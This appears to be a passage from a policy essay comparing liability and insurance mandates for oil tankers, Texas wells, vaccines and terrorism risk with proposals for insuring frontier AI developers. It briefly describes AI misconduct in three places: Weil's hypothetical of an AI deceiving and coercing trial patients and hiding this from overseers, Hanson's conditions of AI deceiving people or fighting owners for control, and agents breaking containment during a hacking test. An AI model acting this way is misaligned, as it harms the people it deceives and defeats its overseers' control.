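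Both companies required the ship to belong to a club. The clubs went on paying for spills, so a Bermuda guarantor would lose money only if a club refused to pay and the guarantor could not recover the money from the owner. The shipping industry knew of perhaps one disputed case in the first 18 months. Because this risk was so small, the two companies could take it on and find reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) despite having no track record. A third scheme asked owners for letters of credit. In the last week before the deadline, The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line* reported that the scheme was likely to withdraw.

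The major clubs had called the Act's risks uninsurable. But in November 1996, less than two years after the deadline, the managers of three of those clubs helped to set up another guarantor, a separate company called SIGCo, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998).

### What happened to the tanker trade

Tankers kept delivering oil to the United States. Chris Horrocks, who represented the world's shipowners' associations and still disliked the Act, told the 1996 hearing that he knew of no disruption to the flow of oil and saw no obvious increase in cost to American consumers. The certificates cost about $70m a year, compared with the Coast Guard's worst-case forecast of $450m. More than half of the tanker fleet relied on the two Bermuda companies.

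The Coast Guard also made the deadline easier to meet by saying it would admit a ship with no certificate on board if the operator could show that it had secured a guarantor, according to a press report on Shoreline's website. The same report put the extra freight that a certified supertanker could earn at about $120,000 for a voyage from the Persian Gulf. Such a ship carries around two million barrels, so the premium was about 6 cents a barrel. Charterers were evidently only slightly worried about a shortage of certified ships.

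Smaller companies paid more of the cost. OMI Petrolink, a Texas firm that carried oil from giant tankers to port, hired ships whose guarantees cost up to $12,000 a voyage, which is only 2.4 cents a barrel on a load of 500,000 barrels. But Petrolink paid more than $1m in 1995, when it made a large loss after years of profit. It could not raise its prices because a bigger competitor insured itself. Its vice chairman blamed the certificates for much of the loss. He was asking Congress to relax the rule, so he had reason to emphasise their cost, but none of the other witnesses disputed that firms able to insure themselves had an advantage.

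Some owners left because of the liability itself. Horrocks knew of a handful of companies that refused to carry heavy oils to the United States. An official of Intertanko, which represents independent tanker owners, said in 1994 that some "quite wealthy companies" had left the tanker business altogether and that banks had become less interested in financing new tankers. He also said more owners had kept sailing to the United States than Intertanko had expected. The world had too many tankers at the time, so charterers could easily replace those that left.

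Owners could meet the requirement partly because it was much lower than the cost of the worst spill. Exxon's insurance club paid $400m after the Valdez disaster, more than twice what a 100,000-ton tanker needed for its certificate. A representative of Greek, Norwegian and Swedish shipowners argued in 1994 that the same spill by an independent owner would have exhausted the owner's $700m of insurance, its other assets and a $1bn federal fund. He proposed requiring $2bn of cover, with a federally chartered insurer to provide what private companies would not. Congress did not adopt the plan, so tanker owners never had to meet a requirement close to the worst possible loss.

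### Bonds for Texas oil wells

An old oil well can leak until someone plugs it. A small operator that is likely to be bankrupt by the time a well needs plugging has little reason to set money aside for the work, which is the judgment-proof problem in a mild and common form. In 2001 Texas extended a partial bonding rule to every operator. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to study what happens when firms can no longer escape these costs through bankruptcy.

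The bonds required of oil well operators are small compared with the cost of plugging their wells. Operators with up to ten wells need a bond of $25,000, and some with more than 100 wells post only $250,000, according to testimony by the Sierra Club, which wanted higher bonds. Plugging a single well has cost $23,000 on average in recent years.

Texas also lets operators replace the bond with a letter of credit, cash, or insurance on individual wells against the cost of plugging (*Tex. Nat. Resources Code Section 91.104*). When the legislature considered *H.B. No. 2020* in 2003, operators could also pay a non-refundable yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond instead.

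The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly licence. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, had assigned renewal months that firms could not change. So in any month of the following year, some firms already had bonds while similar firms did not. Boomhower found, in the study's *Online Appendix*, that firms with different renewal months had produced similar amounts of oil and gas before the rule. The bond therefore probably caused any difference in output between firms with and without bonds during that year. To study the rule's effect on decisions to leave the industry, Boomhower compared firms that came up for renewal shortly before March 2002 with those that came up shortly after.

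### Which Texas producers left

The table gives the share of firms that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February. It covers firms already producing before 1997 and divides them into five groups by size.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
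| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower attributes about five to seven percentage points of the departures in 2002 to the rule. A comparison with Louisiana, which did not introduce the rule, gives an estimate of 7.5 points. Fewer firms than usual left in 2003, so the rule may have hastened some departures that would have happened anyway.

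A fifth of Texas operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year, in 2010 dollars. If one of these firms had ten wells and paid the 12.5% fee on a $25,000 bond, it would have spent $3,125, or at least about 12% of its revenue. The same fee would have been 0.3% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $1m, which was still too small to be in the largest fifth.

According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety history. This gave firms with poor records more reason to leave the market, and the drillers with the worst environmental records did leave.

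### Output and pollution after the rule

The bond requirement reduced oil and gas output by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms. In other years, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output. The comparison with Louisiana suggests a 7% fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Total output in Texas must have fallen by less, because larger firms took over most of the production that small firms gave up.

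Some wells kept producing under new operators. Among the smallest three fifths of firms, 15.6% of leases (the rights to produce oil or gas at a site) passed to another operator during the first year, compared with 9% in the years before and after. Among high-quality leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production that stopped altogether was expensive, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth.

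Firms also caused less damage. Firms leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule reached them and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter across the industry and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in Louisiana. The blowout figures are weaker evidence than the others because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms and had to use state totals.

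The rule did not solve the problem permanently. Orphan wells in Texas, those whose operator has lost its licence, fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010 but had risen to 9,715 by August 2015, according to *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, by the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. The state also plugs wells itself, so the bonds account for only part of the fall. A failing operator still has a reason to abandon its wells if its bonds are worth only a fraction of the cost of plugging them.

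### Whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

Both industries could comply because the required sums were small compared with what most of the industry earned or already insured. A legislature could choose a similarly modest sum for frontier AI. Alphabet could probably meet a $1bn requirement without changing its plans, but no company could buy cover far above $20bn, which Trout takes to be the most insurers would sell it. The tanker case also suggests that the required sum can stay modest even when liability is unlimited. Most tanker owners kept trading under that combination, and Japanese nuclear operators kept operating under it.

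Substitutes for ordinary insurance mattered just as much. If the tanker rule had accepted only a guarantee from one of the shipowners' insurance clubs, and the clubs had refused to provide one, every tanker would have lost access to American ports. An AI law could avoid that by accepting a developer's own assets or a bond, though this would help the largest developers much more than start-ups.

Frontier AI does not meet the condition that the losses be familiar, at least for the harms that most worry supporters of a mandate. Insurers had paid for oil spills for decades, and Texas operators routinely plug wells at a cost that is easy to estimate. Nobody has a claims record for an AI system that disables a power grid or helps someone start a pandemic. Insurers know more about the ordinary losses that technology companies can cause, such as data breaches, so a mandate limited to those would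 be closer to the Texas rule.

Almost every ship that Shoreline and First Line guaranteed already had $500m of cover from a club with a long record of paying. Frontier developers have no comparable mutual, so a company that guaranteed their liabilities would probably have to pay the first claim itself. The tanker episode is therefore good evidence that established insurers can be wrong when they say that nobody will meet a requirement, but much weaker evidence that new insurers would cover catastrophic AI risk within a few months.

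The departure of small firms is the critics' best evidence, because both mandates put the heaviest burden on firms with few assets. In Texas their departure was largely a benefit, because the worst polluters left and firms with better records took over most of their production. It is unclear whether an AI mandate would have the same result, because a small AI developer is not necessarily more dangerous than a large one. Losing small developers would also reduce competition in an industry that already has few competitors.

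Texas production continued because the largest fifth of firms could meet the requirement easily and take over the leases. If an AI mandate required more than even the richest developers could insure or pay, they would be in the same position as the smallest Texas drillers, but with no larger firm to take over their work.

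## Vaccines and terrorism insurance

When the smallest Texas drillers left the business, larger firms took over their wells. The American market for whooping-cough vaccine had no other firms ready to take over in 1984. Two of the three companies that sold it nationally stopped, the third had production problems, and doctors ran short. In late 2001, insurers began to drop cover for terrorist attacks, and some lenders refused to finance buildings without it. Congress responded by moving most injury claims from vaccine makers to a public fund and, in the later case, by promising to pay part of insurers' losses from terrorism.

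### The lawsuits over whooping-cough vaccine

American children in the 1980s received the whooping cough vaccine in a combined shot called DTP, which also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. The shot often caused fever and occasionally seizures. Some parents believed it had also caused permanent brain damage, and a 1982 television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, spread the fear. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine lawsuits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

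Later evidence undermined much of the case that vaccination had caused brain damage. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients with brain disease that their families or doctors had blamed on vaccination. Eleven had a mutation linked to severe epilepsy, but juries in the 1980s had no such genetic test.

Negligence law alone could produce large awards. An Idaho jury found Lederle Laboratories negligent but not strictly liable, and awarded $1.1m to a boy left paralysed after a DTP shot. His lawyers had argued that the company should have developed a safer vaccine.

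Wyeth and Connaught stopped selling DTP in 1984, which left Lederle as the only national supplier. When Lederle's production faltered that year, the Centers for Disease Control told doctors to postpone the doses for toddlers and older children so that infants could get theirs. Connaught later returned, but a House committee counted only two makers of DTP in 1986, and one each for the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

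At the start of the 1980s, a dose of DTP cost well under a dollar. By 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 and said that $8 of this was a reserve for lawsuits. Richard Manning, an economist, tested that explanation in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994). He compared DTP with a similar vaccine that lacked the whooping-cough component and attracted few lawsuits, and attributed most of the price rise to liability.

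Buyers kept paying, partly because states required the vaccine for school, but there was a risk that the last manufacturers would leave the market. No law required them to carry insurance. Lederle said the damages claimed against it were 200 times its yearly sales of the vaccine. Plaintiffs rarely get all they ask for, so the company could expect to pay far less. Still, vaccines earned little for the large drug companies that made them, and a few bad verdicts could cost more than years of sales. General Electric had faced the same choice in 1957 about whether to stay in the reactor business.

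In 1976, insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine. The makers would not supply it until Congress agreed that injured people would sue the federal government instead.

### The no-fault fund

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act became law in November 1986, and its compensation scheme opened in October 1988. Parents who think a vaccine has injured their child must first file a claim against the government. A special master, a kind of judge in a federal court, decides the claim. The parents do not have to show that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time after the dose, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the parents must prove that the vaccine caused it.

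Successful claimants receive the cost of care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The scheme pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays claimants' lawyers, even when the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable and made in good faith.

A tax on each dose pays for the awards. The DTP tax started at $4.56, well below Lederle's $8 reserve. Since 1997 the rate has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a shot against three.

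A family can reject the special master's decision and sue the company, but the Act leaves few grounds for a suit. A maker is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that this provision rules out every claim that the company should have designed a safer vaccine, so the Idaho boy's argument would now fail. A family could still sue over a contaminated batch.

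### What happened to supply and safety

Lawsuits against DTP makers fell sharply, the remaining makers stayed, and others later entered the market. But the liability shield did not guarantee supply. In 2001 and 2002, the country ran short of vaccines against eight of the 11 diseases on the childhood schedule. Wyeth had again stopped making its version of DTP, and this time manufacturing problems and low profits mattered more than lawsuits.

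By 2025 the fund had awarded more than $5bn and still held over $4bn, although general taxation had paid for injuries from before October 1988. A small tax could therefore cover the injuries that the scheme recognises, which suggests that the makers' main difficulty in the 1984 crisis was uncertainty about what juries would award. The tax measures the harm imperfectly. The fund underpays some families because Congress has never raised the $250,000 limits, while some of its early DTP awards probably went to children whose illness was genetic.

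The scheme is also slow, though Congress meant it to be quick. Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom found in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015) that cases took more than five years on average.

The more serious criticism concerns safety. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, warned that the ruling left nobody to ensure that vaccine makers improve their designs as science advances. The tax does not reward such improvements, because it is the same for safer and more dangerous vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, has long made a broader version of this complaint.

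The history of DTP only partly supports the critics. A purified vaccine with milder side effects replaced it during the 1990s, after the shield had taken effect, but American companies were slow to switch, since Japan had adopted such a vaccine in 1981. The purified version also protects for a shorter time. A jury hearing about one injured child would probably favour it, whereas a regulator also has to count the extra cases of whooping cough. Makers still need a licence from the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse or withdraw it, and much of the case for the shield depends on that agency doing its job.

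### Terrorism cover before and after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers thought the risk of terrorism so low that they covered it in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra, according to Hillman (2002), *Terrorism Insurance*, testimony to Congress from its audit office. The attacks cost insurers about $59bn in 2024 dollars (Federal Insurance Office, *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). Reinsurers bore about two thirds of that cost.

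Reinsurers were the first to withdraw terrorism coverage, because no regulator controls their prices or terms. Many of their contracts expired at the start of January 2002, and few of the new ones covered terrorism. Ordinary insurers could then no longer pass these losses on to reinsurers, but in most states they needed the state's approval to add an exclusion to their own policies. An industry body drafted an exclusion and filed it in every state. By 22 February 2002, less than six months after the attacks, 45 states had accepted it.

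If an attack caused more than $25m of insured damage across the whole industry, a property insurer using the exclusion owed nothing, not even the first $25m. Regulators accepted this mainly to keep insurers solvent. They calculated that a $25m loss would threaten 886 companies, about 44% of those selling commercial cover. The five states that had not agreed to the exclusion, including New York, California and Texas, made up more than 35% of the market.

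Nearly all states barred insurers from excluding terrorism from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. About 30 also required fire policies to cover fires regardless of cause. A legislature can evidently make insurers cover a risk they dislike if refusing would mean giving up a whole line of business. That would be harder with frontier AI, because a separate policy for catastrophic losses would have no established business to support it, and insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies.

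### When lenders demand insurance

No law required the owner of an office building to insure it against terrorism, but mortgage contracts had much the same effect, because lenders usually require cover against all risks to protect their collateral. Once insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, an owner could break the terms of a loan without missing a payment.

Hillman collected cases from owners, brokers and banks:

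- A New York contractor could not find terrorism cover at any price for a planned 30-storey apartment building, and its bank would not lend without it.
- A buyer needed $300m of cover for a building that earned $75m a year in rent. An insurer offered it for $6m a year, eight times what the buyer had budgeted for all the building's insurance, and the sale fell through.
- A developer with more than 30 lenders found only one offer, $75m of cover for $1.125m a year. None of its buildings would have cost so little to replace, so it expected to be in technical default.
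- The lender to a Midwestern shopping mall bought a $100m policy itself and sent the owners a bill for $750,000. They persuaded a court to block the demand for the time being.

The $6m quote is a premium rate of 2%, which would be a fair price if terrorists were likely to destroy that building about once in 50 years. The insurer may have had reason to think the building was a target, but it was more probably charging extra because it didn't know the risk. Before the attacks, another owner had paid $60,000 for $80m of cover against all risks including terrorism, a rate of 0.075%. That insurer didn't know the risk either, since nobody had considered an attack on such a scale.

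These cases show that individual deals failed, but they are weak evidence that construction in general did. Hillman could not independently check the accounts, many of them anonymous, and said they did not support firm conclusions about the economy. Two of the backstop's supporters in Congress drew a stronger conclusion from the same testimony, announcing in ALTA's *Representatives Oxley and Kelly Release GAO Report* (2002) that many bank loans and expansion projects had been cancelled or were no longer fully insured.

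The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Insurance* found that by early 2002 the worst predictions had not come true and no major economic problems had appeared. But its summary also cites a finding by Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the shortage of cover was a significant threat to growth. The economy was also recovering from a recession, which would have delayed some buildings regardless of what insurers did.

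A lender can relax an insurance requirement more easily than a legislature can. One bank told Hillman that it would probably review its loans case by case, since forcing a solvent borrower into default could hurt the bank too. Borrowers seeking loans for new projects had less bargaining power because a lender could refuse to lend. An AI developer that relied on loans could face the same requirement even if no law imposed it, while one that funded itself could ignore it.

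### How the government shares terrorism losses

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 created a government backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. The Act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, but it does not set the price or require anyone to buy. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, insurers can claim part of their losses from the government.

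Suppose an attack causes $20bn of insured losses, of which one insurer owes $3bn. The federal scheme pays only if the industry's losses for the year exceed $200m, so this attack qualifies. The insurer's deductible is 20% of the premiums it earned from the covered kinds of insurance in the previous year. If those premiums were $5bn, it pays the first $1bn. It also pays 20% of the remaining $2bn, or $400m, which brings its total to $1.4bn. The government pays the other $1.6bn.

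An insurer that owed less than its deductible for the same attack would receive nothing from the government. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay for losses above $100bn in a year, so an attack costing $130bn could leave policyholders about $30bn short.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance. After an attack, it must recover some of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policies, and it may choose to recover more this way. The surcharge spreads a disaster's cost over firms that had nothing to do with it, as do the retrospective payments that reactor owners owe one another.

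Congress has shifted more of the risk to insurers over time. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of premiums and the government paid 90% of losses above it. Insurers accepted the change, just as reactor owners did when their indemnity shrank. The Federal Insurance Office reports that terrorism cover is generally available and affordable. Insurers earned about $64.1bn in premiums for it between 2003 and 2025, or between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the relevant lines.

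No attack has triggered the programme, so its ability to pay is untested. It is also unclear what the market would have done without it. Some observers in 2002 expected private capital to return. Because the federal protection is free, today's premiums are a poor guide to what cover would cost without it. The programme lapsed for two weeks around New Year 2015, but this gave little evidence of how the market would manage alone. BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners and wants the Act renewed, says that borrowers fell into technical default and financing slowed, but it names no project that was lost.

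The programme is due to expire on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September. The two bills differ, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026), so Congress still had to agree on one text as of early October.

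### Benefits that the seller cannot charge for

A vaccinated child is less likely to infect a baby who is too young for the vaccine, but the baby's parents pay the maker nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dose costs $3 to make and causes $4 of expected harm. Parents will pay $6 for their own child's protection, and other people gain $10. The dose is worth $16 and costs $7 including the harm, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 on each dose and stop making the vaccine.

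This is the best economic argument for relieving a useful industry of liability, and it applies to AI to the extent that people benefit from models without paying for them. It does not establish that a liability shield is the right remedy. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $1 a dose would keep the vaccine on sale and preserve the company's full incentive to make it safer. The argument also fits the events of 1984 poorly, since buyers were willing to pay a price that included $8 for lawsuits. A shortage would have been so harmful because vaccination benefits other people, but it was likely mostly because verdicts were unpredictable.

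The argument is weaker for office buildings, because owners collect most of a building's value in rent, though the city gains some jobs and taxes. The case for the backstop is that insurers could not price attacks by people who choose their targets and adapt to defences. Helping owners does little to weaken deterrence, because they do not commit the attacks. But owners who expect public money after a disaster can become careless about security or about buying cover, which Trout calls charity hazard. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, an insurance executive suggested that Congress might pay for uninsured losses after future attacks.

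A frontier developer resembles the vaccine maker more than the landlord, because its own choices affect how dangerous the product is. But vaccine injuries happen to one child at a time, so a small tax can pay for them, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews each vaccine before anyone can sell it. Congress has created no such review for frontier models, and a single disaster could injure more people than a fund built from small charges could compensate. The terrorism scheme is designed for losses that occur all at once. Using it for AI would be riskier, because a government that paid 80% of a developer's largest losses without charging for the coverage would remove much of the developer's reason to prevent them.

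## Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

A backstop like the terrorism scheme would shift the worst AI losses from developers to taxpayers. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compares frontier AI to blasting, wants developers to be liable for those losses, including ones so large that no victim could collect compensation. His 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a new kind of punitive damages for this purpose, combined with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk in which he was due to present the same three parts.

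### The three parts

Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that this would be a fairly modest extension of existing law, but he did not expect judges to adopt it until they were convinced that AI is that dangerous. He does not want stricter rules for all AI, and in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues suggest easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

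The amount of insurance required would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would test the model and set the amount of cover, and the developer could release it once an insurer agreed to sell that cover at a price the developer could afford. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil also lets a developer insure itself if investors give it enough spare capital. He prefers an insurance requirement to a licence because officials would not have to decide whether the model's benefits justify its risks. The requirement would also restrain executives who think catastrophe impossible, because they would have to satisfy an insurer even if the threat of liability did not worry them.

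Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, or full damages from a company that the disaster had bankrupted, so Weil would have courts charge for the risk of such disasters in these smaller cases.

Weil's proposal for punitive damages requires a boundary between harms that a company could pay for and harms that it couldn't. Weil told Filan that insurance policies seemed to top out at around $10bn, but his paper set the boundary at $1tn. He would start at the lower end of that range and raise the boundary whenever a developer proved it could insure for more. If the boundary were $1tn, courts would treat a $500bn accident as one the developer could pay for and leave it out when calculating punitive damages,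 although hardly any developer could pay that much.

### The formula for punitive damages

Weil explains his formula in a blog post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, are:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, meaning their probability multiplied by their cost.
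- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm that the defendant's conduct could be expected to cause.
- *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the larger risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of disaster, *EP* is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

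Weil's example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from the staff in charge. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average, so *N* is $2bn. Each participant suffered a hundredth of the total harm, so if all the injuries are equally linked to the larger risk, each receives $20m in punitive damages. In total, the developer pays $10m in compensation and $2bn in punitive damages.

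The last part of the formula matters when some injuries reveal more about the danger than others. Suppose instead that only 50 of the victims were deceived patients, with an *EP* of 1, and the other 50 each lost $100,000 to ordinary billing errors, with an *EP* of 0.2. The average *EP* is then 0.6, so each deceived patient receives $33.3m in punitive damages and each victim of a billing error receives $6.7m. The total is still $2bn, but the developer now gains more from preventing deception than from preventing billing errors.

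Weil suggests estimating *N* by having experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. Hypothetical chances of 4% and 5% would multiply to the 0.2% in the example. The total for all the listed ways is a minimum, because the experts may have missed some.

The jury has to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at release. It cannot treat the near miss as new evidence about the odds, though Weil thinks the near miss can reveal what the developer should have known.

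A further problem is that in almost every US state, relatives can sue over a death for what they lost, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost. If a court applied this rule literally, it would award no damages for a quick and painless human extinction. Weil doubts that any judge would go that far, but he wants legislatures to count the value of a life to the person living it. Federal agencies value a life at about $10m, which would put the cost of a million deaths at about $10tn.

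### Why courts would probably refuse

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. The punitive award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

Weil admits that courts are unlikely to make this change themselves. A statute might satisfy the Constitution by warning companies in advance, but he concedes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes that public alarm about AI will one day make outright bans a real possibility, and that requiring companies to pay for harm will then look moderate.

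### When near misses are rare

Weil defines *CT* as expected harm, so his formula awards larger punitive damages when the near miss was less likely, a weakness his example doesn't show. If the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the expected compensable harm was $1m rather than $10m, so each patient's punitive damages rise to $200m and the total to $20bn. A 10% chance of paying $20bn is an expected payment of $2bn, which equals the risk the developer imposed. But if the chance of a near miss was 1%, the total is $200bn, which most developers could not pay.

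Weil also writes that juries could estimate *CT* from the harm the system actually did. The award would then be $2bn no matter how unlikely the near miss was. A developer with a 10% chance of a near miss would expect to pay only $200m for a $2bn risk. So when near misses are rare, the punitive damages are either too large to collect or too small to deter.

Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers can be confident that near misses are unlikely. It also fails if they learn to prevent small incidents without making catastrophes less likely. He sees no strong reason to expect either. He adds that the scheme can work without any developer ever paying punitive damages, as long as developers believe they would have to.

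### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed extra damages for AI near misses in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. Hanson worries less about this than many people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and have little downside if it is low. Like Weil, he would impose strict liability and require insurance.

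Hanson would base damages partly on how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm, such as the system improving itself, deceiving people on purpose or fighting its owners for control. If *H* is the harm to the victims and *k* is the number of contributing conditions, the defendant would owe *(M + H) × F^k*, where *M* and *F* are numbers that legislators would choose in advance.

Suppose *M* is $10m and *F* is 2, and a court finds that three of the conditions contributed to the $10m of harm in the drug trial. The developer owes $20m multiplied by eight, or $160m. A fourth condition would double that amount, and all eight would raise it to $5.1bn.

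A jury could apply this rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and Hanson told Weil that he wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil considers the rule arbitrary because it treats all eight conditions as equally important. Many of the conditions are also matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgement. Weil's own formula measures the risk directly, but most of the numbers in it are very hard to estimate. He would be happy for legislators to enact a simpler rule if they could find one that roughly tracked the risk.

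For the question of a ban, the important difference between Hanson's rule and Weil's is how well an insurer could predict what it might owe. An insurer could calculate the most it might owe for a given amount of harm under Hanson's rule, but under Weil's it would have to guess a jury's estimate of the probability of disaster.

### Insurers in place of auditors

By 2026 the leading proposals for governing frontier AI relied on private auditors. The government would license organisations to check developers' safety work, and each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Some versions would also shield approved developers from lawsuits. One source of the idea is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the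 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities could shop around for a favourable rating, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient.

Weil would have insurers judge how risky each developer is, because they lose money if they get it wrong. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Car insurers still pay for an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

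In this version, the government would set the minimum cover that developers must carry in different circumstances and check that insurers are solvent and behave properly. Insurers would judge the developers by looking at the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely a model is used. They could hire the same experts as an auditor would and make cover conditional on fixing a problem.

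A policy would run for a year and cover the whole company rather than a single model. Weil lists three changes that would require a new assessment:

- The developer starts a new frontier training run.
- It releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, after previously offering access only through its own servers.
- A model turns out to have capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated.

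Ordinary updates would continue under the existing policy.

Weil says that neither of the government's tasks requires expert judgement about which models are safe. This is hard to accept for the first task, setting the minimum cover. If the minimum is to rise with dangerous capabilities, an official has to decide which capabilities count as dangerous and how much cover each one requires. Weil also relies on competition to keep prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too much will lose the client. That requires several insurers who want the business, and American nuclear operators do not have them.

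### Why the mandate stops at what insurers can pay

In 2024 Weil told Filan that the regulator would set the required amount of insurance by estimating the worst harm a system could do. For a frontier model, that could be trillions of dollars. No insurer would sell such a policy and no developer could self-insure for that much, so the requirement would have been a de facto ban on any model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

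The 2026 version avoids this by limiting the mandate to what Weil calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16tn and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover a disaster on that scale. His second reason for the limit is that an insurer facing a claim far beyond its assets would itself be judgment-proof. It would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and its premium would not be informative about the risk.

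For larger disasters, Weil suggests a government backstop and an arrangement like that of American reactor owners, with every frontier developer owing a share of the damages if one of them caused a catastrophe. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this arrangement would give developers a reason to build safety tools and give them to their rivals. Weil would also keep punitive damages, require insurers to publish their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

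Weil argues that insuring against smaller harms also reduces the risk of larger ones, because many of the same precautions prevent both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Weil blames weakened safeguards and failed containment, which the gravest scenarios would also involve. His argument is plausible for theft and escape, but less convincing for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do great damage, because such a system might never cause the small claims that would alert an insurer.

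### Whether an unaffordable premium is a ban

Weil writes that if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford the premium, the system is working, because the premium has shown that the activity does more harm than good. He adds that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums in proportion to its risks.

This is a good answer for the largest companies if the requirement stays within what insurers will sell. Trout estimates that any one company could buy at most $20bn of cover. At 2%, the rate one insurer quoted for an office building after the attacks of September 2001, the premium for that much cover would be $400m a year. Even at 10% it would be $2bn. Alphabet could pay that, but a start-up with little revenue could not.

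The answer doesn't apply if nobody offers the cover at any price, because there is then no premium from which to judge the risk. In his 2024 version, Weil allowed for this by letting developers insure themselves. He does not mention that option in his 2026 essay, and including it would weaken his case for using insurers as auditors, since no outsider would check a self-insured developer's work.

Peter McCluskey, replying to Hanson in a post also called *Foom Liability*, at first considered the idea a near-total ban. He later came to favour requiring the most ambitious AI companies to carry between $10bn and $100bn of insurance. He also speculated about what would happen if governments agreed on such a rule internationally.

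| Outcome | What would happen | McCluskey's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Insurers are reluctant to write the policies, and governments enforce the rule strictly | 5% |
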